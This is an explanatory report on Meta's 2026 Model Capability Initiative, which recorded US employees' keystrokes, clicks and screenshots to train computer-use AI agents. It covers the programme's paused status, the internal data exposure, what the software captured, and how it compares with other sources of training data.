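# Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI agents

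## What Meta did and where the programme stands

The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) was a programme in which Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, recorded how its employees used their work computers. Meta announced it in April 2026 and installed the recording software, also called MCI, on the computers of its employees in the United States. The software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train its AI models to get better at operating a computer the way an office worker does. On 22 June 2026 the company paused the programme because it turned out that everyone who worked there could access the collected data. The programme had not resumed by 11 September, the date of the latest report on its status.

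### Meta, AI agents and computer use

Meta Superintelligence Labs develops Meta's AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up the unit in mid-2025, after the company's newest models, Llama 4, had fallen short of expectations. He announced eleven hires from rival AI companies in a single memo (Fortune, 2025). He brought in Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, to lead the unit, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale AI had built its business on collecting data from contractors' work, according to the Platformer column *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

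Paul and Rozen, reporting for Reuters, define AI agents as automated systems that can execute tasks on behalf of a user. An agent does this by taking actions over many steps. If someone asks for help with an expense claim, an ordinary chatbot explains how to file it, whereas an agent would open the expenses site, fill in the form, attach the receipt and submit it.

One kind of agent, the coding agent, works mostly in text. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Meta's executives had coding agents in mind when they planned the company's 2026 restructuring. Zuckerberg later told staff that the executives had been "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

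The other way is computer use, which MCI was about. The agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Usually the model receives an image of the screen and produces an action, such as a click, some typed text or a key combination. A program carries out the action and sends the model an image of the updated screen, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or gives up. Nobody has to rebuild the software for the agent, because it can in principle use anything a person can operate with a mouse and keyboard. But even a routine task can take dozens of small actions, and one wrong click near the start can spoil all the later ones.

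### The announcement of 21 April 2026

A staff AI research scientist announced MCI on Tuesday 21 April, in a memo on the Superintelligence Labs team's internal channel. Reuters made it public the same day in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software was to run on a list of work-related apps and websites, and would also take occasional snapshots of the screen. Paul and Horwitz explain in a shorter Reuters version of the story that the snapshots were meant to give context to the clicks and keystrokes.

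According to the memo, the purpose was to improve Meta's models where they still did badly at reproducing how people interact with computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Employees could "help our models get better simply by doing their daily work".

Office workers use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts without thinking. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes the internal announcement in which Meta told staff that AI models excelled at research and at technical skills like coding, but "still lack some of the basic ways that humans use computers". A dropdown menu might trip up a model that can write a working program because the menu shows its options only after a click, often hides some of them until the user scrolls, and closes if the next click lands in the wrong place. A keyboard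 shortcut may have no button on the screen for the model to find.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, gave the same reason in public. He said that if Meta was building agents to help people with everyday tasks on computers, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", such as mouse movements, button clicks and dropdown menus. He added that Meta would use the data only for model training, not for performance assessments, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content". He did not say which types of data those safeguards would exclude. Roytburg (2026) received much the same statement by email for the Fortune article *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*.

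The day before the announcement, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told employees in a separate memo that Meta would step up its internal data collection under its "AI for Work" effort, which it was renaming the Agent Transformation Accelerator. He envisioned a company in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees "direct, review and help them improve". The agents were also meant to notice when a person felt the need to step in, so that they could do better next time. Bosworth did not explain how Meta would train such agents. When Reuters asked, Stone acknowledged that the MCI recordings would be among the inputs.

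Employees therefore received two explanations of the programme's purpose within two days. The scientist wrote about models' difficulty using menus and keys, which a model could in principle overcome without learning much about anybody's job, while Bosworth wrote about the jobs themselves. The explanations are compatible, because an agent that cannot pick an item from a menu cannot do much office work. But the two purposes require very different amounts and kinds of data, and an employee who had read both memos could fairly wonder which purpose Meta had designed the software to serve.

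When an employee asked about opting out of the recording, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a company laptop, according to screenshots of the exchange reported by Platformer. Meta did not install the software for employees in Europe.

### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 21 April: Meta announces MCI to its staff, and Reuters reports the memo.
- 23 April: Meta confirms that it will lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people.
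- 20 May: Meta carries out the layoffs.
- 29 May: Paul and Sterling of Reuters report that MCI collects more than Meta first described.
- 2 June: News emerges of concessions to employees, among them an option to pause the recording for 30 minutes.
- 22 June: Meta pauses MCI, on the day an engineer warns colleagues that the collected data is open to the whole company.
- 2 July: At a town hall, a meeting for employees, Bosworth says that any restart would be on an opt-in basis.
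- 11 September: Business Insider reports that the suspension is still in force.

Reuters' original article on MCI also mentioned Meta's plan to cut 10% of its workforce, so many employees will have read about the recording and the layoffs together. Meta had also been preparing a further round of cuts for November, but Zuckerberg called it off on the night of 19 May, hours before the first round, according to a Reuters account quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) summarises Meta's concessions, which became known through a memo obtained by The Information, a technology news site. Besides the 30-minute pause, Meta promised stronger privacy protections and let some employees request exemptions.

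### The latest known status

Meta has paused MCI but has not cancelled it. When the company announced the pause, its spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that Meta was investigating and had so far found no sign of employees opening the data improperly. Meta declined to say how long the pause would last. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites a source who said the tool was still running on the afternoon of the announcement. Clayton explained that switching it off for everyone would take time.

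Meta will not turn MCI back on until it is confident in its safeguards, according to the summary of WIRED's reporting in Slashdot's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. At the town hall on 2 July, Bosworth said that a revived programme would be opt-in, recording only employees who had agreed to it, which reversed his answer in April. By September the wording was slightly looser. Business Standard, relaying Business Insider, reported that Meta had indicated participation would be "optional", which could also mean recording everyone except those who object. Bosworth's commitment is more specific, but he made it orally at an internal meeting, and Meta has published no terms for a second version.

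Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a chronology dated 28 October, gives 11 September as the date the programme's status was last confirmed. As of early December, no outlet appears to have reported a restart, a cancellation or a successor. This is weak evidence that MCI is still off, because Meta announced the first version only internally and the press learned of it from a leak. A small opt-in version could perhaps run for some time before outsiders noticed.

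Meta kept releasing agents in the meantime. On 9 July, seventeen days after the pause, Superintelligence Labs released a model built for agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* lists "major gains in tool and computer use" among the model's improvements. Sood (2026), in *Meta's latest AI model is Muse Spark 1.1*, described it as able to use apps, browse the web and operate a person's computer for them. Meta released a personal agent for the general public on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026) and what it called its most capable models to date on 12 October (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026). In November it released a cheaper model for running agents (Deutscher, *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents*, 2026).

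It is unclear whether any MCI recordings went into these models. Bosworth told the July town hall that a review of the security incident indicated that no employee data had been used to train AI. He may have meant only the data involved in the incident. If he meant everything MCI had recorded, and he was right, Meta probably achieved the computer-use gains it advertised a week later without the "real examples" that Stone had said its models needed. Business Standard wrote in mid-September that Meta had still not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained models on them.

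### Where the information comes from

Meta has published no technical description of MCI. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from leaked memos, employees who talked to reporters and short statements by company spokespeople. Reuters worked from the two April memos, a question-and-answer document for staff, posts on internal forums and a recording of the July town hall. Platformer had screenshots of internal discussions. Business Insider was the first to report the pause, and WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* that Meta told the magazine about the pause before telling its employees. WIRED calls the programme the Model Compatibility Initiative, while Reuters and most other outlets call it the Model Capability Initiative.

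The dates and the stated purpose are about as reliable as leaked material can be. Several newsrooms reported the April announcement, Meta's spokespeople confirmed its main points, and the company did not dispute Bosworth's quoted remarks, according to Token Runner. It is harder to establish what the software did on a given laptop, where the data went and who could read it, and Meta has said little about these points. In May Dave Arnold, another spokesman, confirmed to Paul and Sterling roughly how many apps and websites the tool covered, but declined to answer detailed questions about how much data it was collecting or whether it was legal.

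The fullest technical account available to reporters came from an employee who analysed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted her findings internally. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same results. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not address her specific claims. Two of her colleagues told Reuters that the post later disappeared, and Arnold declined to say whether Meta had taken it down.

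## What the software recorded

Meta told its employees that MCI would log mouse and keyboard input in a set of work apps and take occasional screenshots. Employees who later went through the tool's logs said it also recorded copied text, visited web addresses and the times a laptop went to sleep. Meta has confirmed its original description but disputes what employees concluded from the logs.

### Computers, apps and websites

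Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the programme covered full-time staff and contingent workers in the United States, meaning people on temporary contracts or employed through an agency. Meta said it would record only on company devices, not on employees' phones. A pop-up on the laptop asked the user to enable the tool, although Bosworth had already said that employees could not decline. heise's *After protests* reports that some employees kept ignoring the pop-up and others disabled the software in their device settings, so the recordings probably never covered everyone Meta intended.

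Once enabled, MCI ran on apps and websites that Meta had approved in advance. Paul and Sterling report that the list Meta shared with staff had more than 200 entries. It included Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, drawing on Reuters and CNBC, also names Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, the messaging app Slack and GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code.

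The other 190 or so entries are not public, and neither is any list of exclusions. In principle, MCI should have ignored any app or website that Meta had not approved, such as an employee's bank if its website was not on the list. But approval applied to the whole app, including any personal use. Employees raised this about Gmail, where many people also have a personal account. According to screenshots Platformer obtained, Bosworth answered that Gmail was "an approved context" and that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. He did not mention any way for the software to distinguish a personal inbox from a work one. Similarly, an employee who used LinkedIn on a work laptop to look for another job before the May layoffs may have left a record of the search.

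It is also unclear whether screenshots captured only the approved app or the whole screen. An image of the whole screen taken while someone typed in Slack could include a medical form open in a window beside it.

### Inputs and screenshots

The pointer movements, clicks and key presses that MCI logged mean little without an image of the screen. A click 812 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 440 from the top, for example, could have landed on the "Approve" button of an expenses form or on an empty part of the page.

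Meta has not disclosed how often MCI took screenshots. Press reports call them occasional or periodic, which could mean once every few seconds or once an hour. It is also not known what triggered them. A timer would produce images even while the employee was only reading. Taking a screenshot at each click would suit training better, because each action would then come with the screen the employee was looking at.

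A screenshot of a password field shows only dots, but a keystroke log contains the password itself unless the recorder deliberately skips such fields. Employees worried that MCI would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard. Stone said Meta's safeguards protected "sensitive content", which may have included password fields, but Meta has not publicly described a filter for them.

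Arnold said in May that MCI focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. But in a leaked recording of a company meeting, Zuckerberg told employees that Meta was using the programme "to feed a very large amount of content into the AI model", according to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*. He may have used "content" loosely to mean data. Still, a log of every keystroke contains the text that the person typed, and a screenshot contains whatever was on the screen. Arnold's statement is about what Meta hoped to learn from the recordings, so it could be true even if the recordings contained many of people's emails.

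In June, Meta told employees that MCI would summarise their activity instead of recording the exact words they entered, heise reports. *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (Drecksler, 2026), citing The Information, adds that Meta would limit access to the raw data to a "handful of engineers". If MCI still collected raw data, it may have captured the exact keystrokes and summarised them afterwards, or it may have kept clicks and screenshots and summarised only the typed text. Losing the exact text would have mattered little if Meta only wanted to teach a model to use menus and shortcuts, since a model does not need the wording of an email to learn which keys send it.

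### Messages from people without the software

MCI's screenshots could capture messages from people other than the employee whose computer it ran on. If someone in Meta's Dublin office wrote to a colleague in California, the message would appear on the colleague's screen, and the next screenshot could include it. The keystroke log would contain only the colleague's reply.

Meta acknowledged this in its question-and-answer document for staff. One entry addressed whether the tool would record a chat between an employee outside the United States and an American colleague. Meta answered that if the colleague had the tool enabled, "that activity would be captured", and that the same applied to email. Paul and Sterling summarise the document as saying that the tool would capture the contents of any email or direct message sent to US personnel, wherever the sender was. Occasional screenshots would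 not capture all of this, because many messages appear and disappear between two images. Meta may have worded the answer cautiously, or MCI may have been able to read text from the apps directly.

Arnold said Meta had told its employees abroad about the recording "in the interest of transparency". They got no pop-up to accept or ignore, because there was nothing on their computers to enable. They could avoid being recorded only by not writing to American colleagues in the approved apps. Recording employees in Europe raised questions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

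The document addressed Meta's own staff, but screenshots could also capture information about people outside the company. The recordings could include a job applicant's email to a Meta recruiter, or a relative's email to an employee's personal Gmail account if it was open on the work laptop. According to Platformer, employees also asked how Meta would avoid capturing its users' personal information. An engineer investigating a fault in someone's Instagram account may well have that person's details on the screen.

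### What employees found in the log files

The employee who analysed MCI's log files with Claude found that Meta had attached the tool to data security software that its computers were already running, Paul and Sterling report. Companies use such software to notice when someone copies confidential files or sends them out of the company, so it usually has deep access to the machine. By her account, the connection gave MCI access to several things that Meta's announcement had not mentioned:

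- changes that employees made to code
- the addresses of the web pages they visited
- anything they copied to the clipboard, the computer's temporary store for copying and pasting
- the times at which the computer went to sleep and woke up

She also found that MCI stored this information unencrypted, less securely than the existing software did.

Someone who combined these additions with the mouse and keyboard data could reconstruct a task from beginning to end. For example, a programmer fixing a bug might open the bug report in her browser, copy the error message, search for it in VS Code, change two lines and paste a link to the fix into Slack. Mouse and keyboard data would show a series of movements in a series of windows. The web address identifies the report she started from, the clipboard shows what she copied from one app to another, and the code change records the result.

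This was the employee's own argument. With data on that scale, she wrote, Meta could produce "a complete behavioral model" of a knowledge worker's job. She contrasted an AI that merely clicks a dropdown menu for someone with one that knows which menu to open, what to pick from it, where to paste the result and what to do afterwards. Meta had announced the first kind of AI in the scientist's memo. Bosworth's memo of the day before was closer to the second kind, since it promised a rigorous effort to gather "data and evals" on every type of interaction in its employees' work, as Reuters reported. (Evals are tests of what a model can do.)

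Arnold replied that the post's conclusions were "fundamentally inaccurate", without specifying what Meta was denying. He could have meant the list of recorded items, the claim about encryption or only the inference that Meta could build a model of a whole job. He could easily have said that MCI never read the clipboard, but he did not. This does not prove that the post was right, because companies often refuse to discuss the details of their security software, whether or not the claims about it are true.

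Other employees got the same results, so it is unlikely that one person simply misread the files, but they could all have misunderstood them in the same way. If MCI ran on top of the security software, the logs may have mixed data from both programs, and some of what the employees found could have been security data that Meta would have collected anyway. According to Entrepreneur, a source told Business Insider that Meta had monitored activity on its machines in some capacity for years. The logs would also show only what the software collected, not what Meta later selected for training.

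"Complete" is an overstatement in any case. No log contains the hallway conversation that led an engineer to change approach, or a manager's reason for not answering a message. She is more convincing on the narrower point that the items she listed are much more useful for learning a sequence of work than for learning how to operate a menu.

### Where the recordings went

MCI sent the data from the laptops to Meta's own systems. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the internal security notice of 22 June concerned employee data in 45,000 Hive tables. This is the clearest indication of where the laptop data ended up. Facebook engineers originally developed Hive, a system for storing and searching very large collections of data. A Hive table resembles a spreadsheet that can have billions of rows.

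The tables held "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to documents WIRED saw. The prompts were presumably instructions that employees had typed to AI assistants such as Metamate. The source of the transcriptions is less clear, because Meta never announced that MCI would record sound. They may have been written transcripts of meetings that someone had open on the screen. MCI could have captured performance data the same way, for example if a manager wrote an employee's review in an approved app. Allwork.Space reports that the list also included "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)", apparently a scale for how confidential a piece of data is.

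These categories have little to do with dropdown menus. The notice confirms that, whatever MCI's focus was, a good deal of content reached the tables, which anyone at the company could open until Meta dealt with the fault. One employee who commented on the incident recalled a promise that Meta would use the data only after "aggressive filtering". If so, Meta may have planned to store the data before filtering it, and the tables would then have held the material that the filter was supposed to remove.

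### Internet quotas and batteries

Recording and uploading all this strained employees' laptops and internet connections. Paul and Sterling saw internal posts in which employees complained that their home internet usage had jumped, and that in some cases MCI had used up a month's quota within days. Drecksler notes that others complained the tool slowed their devices. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that more than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme, citing battery drain among their concerns.

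Stephane Kasriel, a vice president at Superintelligence Labs, responded in a memo on 2 June that his team had introduced "several optimizations" to reduce MCI's effect on battery life, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Meta eases monitoring of employees’ computer use after fierce backlash from staff* (2026) describes the memo as an admission that MCI had drained batteries and increased home data use. The passages quoted by Reuters are more guarded, saying only that Meta had "heard your concerns". But Meta also offered exemptions to people who feared bandwidth problems at home or had limited access to power in the field, which it would hardly have done if it had thought the complaints were baseless.

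How much data could such a tool produce? The real rate is not public, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose MCI took a screenshot of 500 KB every 5 seconds for 8 hours:

- 12 images a minute × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 5,760 images a day
- 5,760 images × 500 KB = 2,880,000 KB, or about 2.9 GB a day

An employee using a mobile hotspot with a 15 GB monthly allowance would run out on the sixth working day, much as the complaints describe. On a home connection limited to 1,000 GB a month, the same employee would barely notice the usage. Reaching that limit in five days would take 200 GB a day, about seventy times as much as in the example.

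So the people who complained either had small quotas or had laptops that were sending far more than this. Uncompressed images could explain the complaints, because a picture of a 2,560 by 1,600 pixel screen takes up about 12 MB, and one every 5 seconds comes to about 71 GB a day. A fault that made the software upload the same files repeatedly could also explain them.

Keystrokes are very unlikely to have been the cause. Even 20,000 key presses in a day, at a generous 100 bytes each, add up to only 2 MB, the size of four screenshots in the example. The complaints are therefore indirect evidence that MCI either took screenshots more often than "occasional" suggests or collected something else just as bulky. Meta could settle the question by publishing the volume of data, but Arnold declined to give it.

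### How MCI differed from ordinary workplace monitoring

Many employers already record much of the same data as MCI. RTÉ names Hubstaff, Teramind and Veriato among dozens of vendors whose products track active hours, idle time, keystrokes per minute and the apps an employee uses, and often take screenshots at random intervals. In a 2023 survey by Resume Builder, 96% of American firms with remote staff used some kind of monitoring software.

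Such products measure workers by turning a day into a few figures next to a name, so that a manager can see who was busy. Which keys someone pressed hardly matters, as long as the software counts them. Training an agent depends heavily on the order of the keys and the state of the screen, while the person's name is of no use. Zuckerberg relied on this difference when he defended the programme. According to TechStory, he told employees in the leaked audio that nobody had used the data for "surveillance or performance tracking" and that Meta had stripped out identifying markers.

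Despite its different purpose, MCI was no less intrusive than a monitoring product. If anything it had to keep more, because a monitoring product can discard the text once it has counted the keystrokes. Anyone who had the recordings and could link them to a person could also have worked out the usual monitoring measures, such as idle time from the gaps between keystrokes and a rough working day from the computer's sleep and wake times. Meta had promised employees that it would not use the recordings this way.

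RTÉ also traces monitoring back to 1913, when Henry Ford's supervisors timed workers at his Highland Park factory to a tenth of a second. It argues that MCI broke with that history because its purpose was to train the workers' replacements. Platformer sees more continuity, comparing MCI to Taylorism, the practice of breaking skilled work into measurable motions so that managers could standardise it, speed it up and give it to cheaper workers. The comparison holds in one important respect, because Taylor's followers used stopwatches both to find out who was slow and to learn how a skilled worker did the job, so that somebody else could do it.

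## Why Meta wanted recordings of its own employees

AI companies can train a chatbot on text that people have already published, but almost nobody publishes a record of how they work on a computer. Meta's employees could supply such records every working day, and the company was already paying their salaries. Zuckerberg also told staff that they were better examples for a model to learn from than the contractors AI companies usually hire. That argument is weaker than the one about scarce data, because it rests on assumptions that are false for much of what MCI recorded.

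### The missing data

The web has plenty of text about using software, such as help pages on how to file an expense claim and forum answers on why the form keeps rejecting a receipt. A model trained on these pages can recite the steps, but the pages do not contain trajectories, which are ordered records of what was on the screen at each step and what the person did next. Finished work does not contain them either. A spreadsheet posted online shows the final figures, but not the wrong filters its maker tried first or the menu where she found the right one.

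In 2024, when he was still running Scale AI, Wang told an interviewer from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that for many of the capabilities AI companies wanted, "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data". Platformer also quotes him as saying "There's no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere". Scale AI sold data, so Wang had an interest in calling it scarce. But on the day MCI became public, Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) also presented the programme as a sign of how hard it is to find good interactive training data.

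Platformer connects MCI to fears of a "data wall", the point at which AI companies have used up most of the good text that is easy to get. The lack of computer-use data is a somewhat different problem. A company running low on text can license books or newspaper archives, but no comparable store of computer-use recordings ever existed, so somebody has to make them.

Meta was also worse placed than some of its rivals. Its years of click data from Facebook and Instagram come from people scrolling through feeds. Google and Microsoft run email and spreadsheet programs that much of the world uses at work, though they may not be able to use their customers' activity for training. Meta has no similar programs. It was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had recently introduced tools that let an agent control a user's computer or browser, as LeadDev noted in its article on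 MCI.

### Scale AI and its contractors

Meta had already spent heavily on the problem. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which valued the whole company at about $29 billion. The deal also brought in Wang, so the price is not a measure of what the data business alone was worth to Meta.

Scale AI pays its contractors through subsidiaries. AFP (2025) reported that one of these, Outlier, advertised work for experts in subjects such as biology at $30 to $50 an hour. Another, Remotasks, paid around one US cent for tasks that could take several hours. Workers have sued Scale AI in the United States, accusing it of failing to pay them and of misclassifying them as contractors.

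Ten months after buying nearly half of a data supplier, Meta started recording its own staff, partly for the reason Zuckerberg gave them: employees made better examples than contractors. Buying data from outside also has drawbacks. Every hour costs money, someone has to invent the tasks, and the requests can give away secrets. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports that AI labs tell their suppliers little about what they need, because a request for a particular kind of data could reveal where a lab is trying to improve its models.

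Meta had a recent example of this risk. In early April 2026 it suspended its work with Mercor, a startup that hires contractors to train AI and has also worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers had reached Mercor through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), they may have obtained details of how the labs train their models. No report links this breach to MCI, which Meta announced less than three weeks later. Meta had probably been preparing the software for longer than that, so the breach can at most have strengthened an existing case for it.

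### What Zuckerberg told employees

Zuckerberg defended MCI at an all-hands meeting on 30 April. More Perfect Union, a labour-focused media organisation, published leaked audio of his remarks on 19 May, the day before the layoffs. IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* noted that Meta had not publicly confirmed that the audio was authentic. But the remarks fit what Meta's spokespeople had said about the programme, and the company does not appear to have denied them.

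AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", Zuckerberg said. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as telling employees that their average intelligence was significantly higher than that of "the average set of people that you can get to do tasks", evidently meaning contractors. For example, if employees built tools or solved tasks that helped teach a model to code, he expected Meta's models to improve faster than those of competitors without "thousands and thousands of extremely strong engineers".

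This may be true of a small AI company, but Google and Microsoft have thousands of strong engineers too. More importantly, the example does not describe MCI. An engineer who solves a task to teach a model has chosen the problem and knows what a correct answer looks like, whereas MCI recorded whatever the engineer happened to be doing. Meta was pursuing both methods that spring, as it was also moving engineers into AI training work, and Zuckerberg defended the recording by citing the merits of having engineers teach models.

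His argument justifies MCI only if some premises he did not state are also true. Able people's skill must be visible in their clicks and keystrokes. The ordinary work of Meta's employees must include the tasks that agents need to learn. And a very large amount of unlabelled recording must be more useful for training than a smaller amount in which every task has a stated goal and a known result.

### Whether skill shows in clicks

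A senior engineer picks an item from a dropdown menu in much the same way as a temp does, so ability hardly matters for this task. The engineer may even be a worse example, because people who know a program well often set up shortcuts that work only on their own computers.

Ability matters much more if the aim is to teach an agent the job itself, as Bosworth's memo described. But a lot of an expert's skill doesn't show up in what she types. If an engineer studied an error message for four minutes and then changed one character, MCI would have recorded little besides that keystroke during that time. The log would still show which file she opened and which ones she ignored, and a model could learn from such choices if it saw enough of them. But it would have to infer her reasons, whereas an AI company can pay a contractor to write theirs down.

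AI companies can also hire contractors with more expertise than average. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October because AI labs want professionals' judgement to teach and grade their models. Token Runner found Mercor advertising $70 to $120 an hour for machine-learning experts and $60 to $180 for people in finance. In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed at least 500 of the tutors who trained its chatbot Grok, telling them it no longer needed most generalists and would hire more specialists.

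So others share Zuckerberg's view that capable people make better teachers. But his competitors can hire capable people by the hour, and for tax law or medicine they can hire someone far better qualified than a Meta engineer. Meta's advantage is mostly in software engineering, where it already employs the experts.

### Whether ordinary work covers the right tasks

MCI covered more than engineers. Meta also employs recruiters, lawyers, accountants and salespeople, and many of the approved apps, such as Gmail and Slack, are common in other offices. An agent that learned to use those apps from Meta's staff could use them elsewhere, but Metamate exists only at Meta. Meta's staff also don't check patients into hospitals or settle insurance claims, so an agent meant for those jobs would have to learn them from other people.

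Ordinary work is also very repetitive. If 1,000 employees each send 30 emails a day, one day of recordings will contain 30,000 examples of sending an email and perhaps one of correcting a rejected payroll entry. A company that hires contractors can ask them to do 500 payroll corrections.

Engineers' work was changing as well. Google announced in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to Platformer. If Meta's engineers were working in a similar way, MCI would have captured many instructions to coding agents and long stretches of engineers reading the agents' output. Those recordings would suit Bosworth's plan fairly well, since he wanted agents to learn from the moments when a person felt the need to step in, though they would be poor material for teaching a model to write code.

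The recording probably changed what people did on their laptops. LeadDev quotes a critic who expected tracked employees to feel uncomfortable and turn to other devices. Bosworth had more or less recommended using another device for personal email. People would presumably move their most sensitive work first, such as a pay negotiation or a complaint about a manager, and keep routine work on their laptops. There are no figures on how many employees did so.

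### Whether volume makes up for missing labels

When an AI company pays a contractor to record a task, it first gives her an instruction, such as "move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell everyone who was coming". That instruction serves as a label for the recording, because it describes what she was trying to do. The company can also check the calendar afterwards to see whether she did it.

The employees MCI recorded had received no such instruction. One might open her calendar, answer two Slack messages, go to lunch and then move a meeting. Before a model could learn the task from this recording, Meta would have to work out where the task began, what she was trying to do and whether she succeeded.

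In 2024 Pierre-Louis Vouteau was running a British education company that sold mathematics problems to OpenAI. The problems came with answers, so researchers could check a model's work. Shao reports that this led Vouteau to look for office records that also came with known results. An order for stock, for instance, is more useful if another record shows whether the goods reached the warehouse. His Paris startup, OOAK, now sells such data to American AI labs. By Vouteau's account, its revenue over the past two months works out at more than $100 million a year, and its staff has grown from three in June to about 30 now.

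Meta's method had the advantage of being cheap. Meta has not said how many people it recorded, but suppose the number was 10,000, for six hours a day:

- 10,000 employees × 6 hours = 60,000 hours a day
- 60,000 hours × $50, the top of Outlier's advertised range = $3 million a day

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star. Meta could therefore have collected recordings that would cost about $3 million a day to buy, without paying extra wages. It would still have had to pay to store the recordings and make them usable.

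Each extra hour of recording is probably worth less than the one before, though, since a model is unlikely to learn much from its 30,000th email. Shao points out that labs may also buy less data for a given kind of work once their models can carry skills over from similar tasks.

Zuckerberg's two selling points, smart people and "a very large amount of content", apply to different kinds of learning. Volume helps most with small actions such as clicks, which need little separate labeling because the next screenshot shows whether, for example, a menu opened. The employee's intelligence makes no difference until the tasks are long, and in long tasks the missing goals and results are a serious problem.

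### How the alternatives compare

Meta could have obtained training data for computer use in several other ways, and it may well have used some of them alongside MCI.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Labelling | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' everyday work, as in MCI | Low, because the employer already pays the salaries | High, but only for one employer's work | None at first | Under Meta's original rules, employees could not decline |
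| Contractors who record set tasks | Typically $20 to $200 an hour | Real software, invented tasks | Good | Contractors agree in return for pay |
| Public screen videos | Very low | Real software, but often edited | Narration may give the goal; clicks and keys are missing | Uploaders chose to publish, usually for human viewers |
| Bought company records | About $50,000 to $2 million a deal | High, but without the clicks | Possible, if the records include results | The company agrees; its staff often do not know |
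| Simulated software | High to build, low to reuse | Depends on the simulation | Automatic | Nobody is under observation while the agent practises |

The hourly range for contractors is what the American television programme *60 Minutes* gave for typical AI trainers, according to Token Runner. Suppliers advertise many kinds of recording. OpenTrain AI's *Hire AI Trainers to Scale Your Computer Use Agent Data* offers people who will demonstrate tasks in software of the client's choice. Claru's *Office & Coworking Video Capture* (2026) offered Americans $15 an hour to film their own working day from a first-person view, including meetings and desk-side conversations. The pay goes to the person filming, although colleagues would presumably appear in the footage.

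Screen videos are the cheapest source, since people have already uploaded many software tutorials. Narrators often say what they are about to do, which labels the action. But a video contains only pictures and sound, so although the pointer may be visible, a model would have to infer the exact clicks and key presses from changes on the screen. Keyboard shortcuts leave few clues. Tutorial makers also tend to cut out their mistakes, so the videos contain few examples of how to recover from one.

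Company records such as emails, chats and project files can show why people made a decision and how it turned out, but they do not show anyone operating a program. OOAK typically licenses them from companies with 50 to 500 employees, for $50,000 to $1 million a deal. Its software replaces each person's name with a substitute that stays the same in every email and file, so a lab can still follow a decision from one tool to the next. OOAK's staff then check the data for identifying details, and the company that supplied it must approve the release.

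Stenlund (2026), in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, a Swedish article that draws on Business Insider, describes a rougher market in which some offers run from $100,000 to $2 million and some companies get only 48 hours to accept. Legal and accounting records are in particular demand because buyers expect to automate that work. Employees often do not know that their employer could sell their messages, and an employer's right to use the messages does not clearly include a right to sell them for training. When Google planned to buy old data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines for $10 million, former employees objected. Google replied that it did not intend to buy personal data and that sensitive material would be left out or de-identified. The analysis firm Gartner expects annual spending on AI training data of all kinds to rise from less than $1 billion in 2025 to nearly $6.5 billion in 2027.

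Simulated software avoids the labelling problem. Developers build a copy of an email program or an accounting system, set the agent a task and let a program check the result. The agent can fail thousands of times without sending a real email. But realistic copies are hard to build, and a practice inbox with a dozen tidy messages is much easier to search than a real one with 40,000. OOAK therefore uses its licensed records to build simulations, so even an agent that practises in a simulation may be learning from real employees' correspondence.

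### Other companies that collected real work

Several other AI companies have collected real work or announced plans to do so, but none is publicly known to have logged keystrokes across its workforce for training, as Meta did. Common Dreams quotes Chen Avnery, an adviser on AI governance, as saying of the Meta case that "every company is training AI on their employees" and "Meta just said it out loud," but the public evidence does not go that far.

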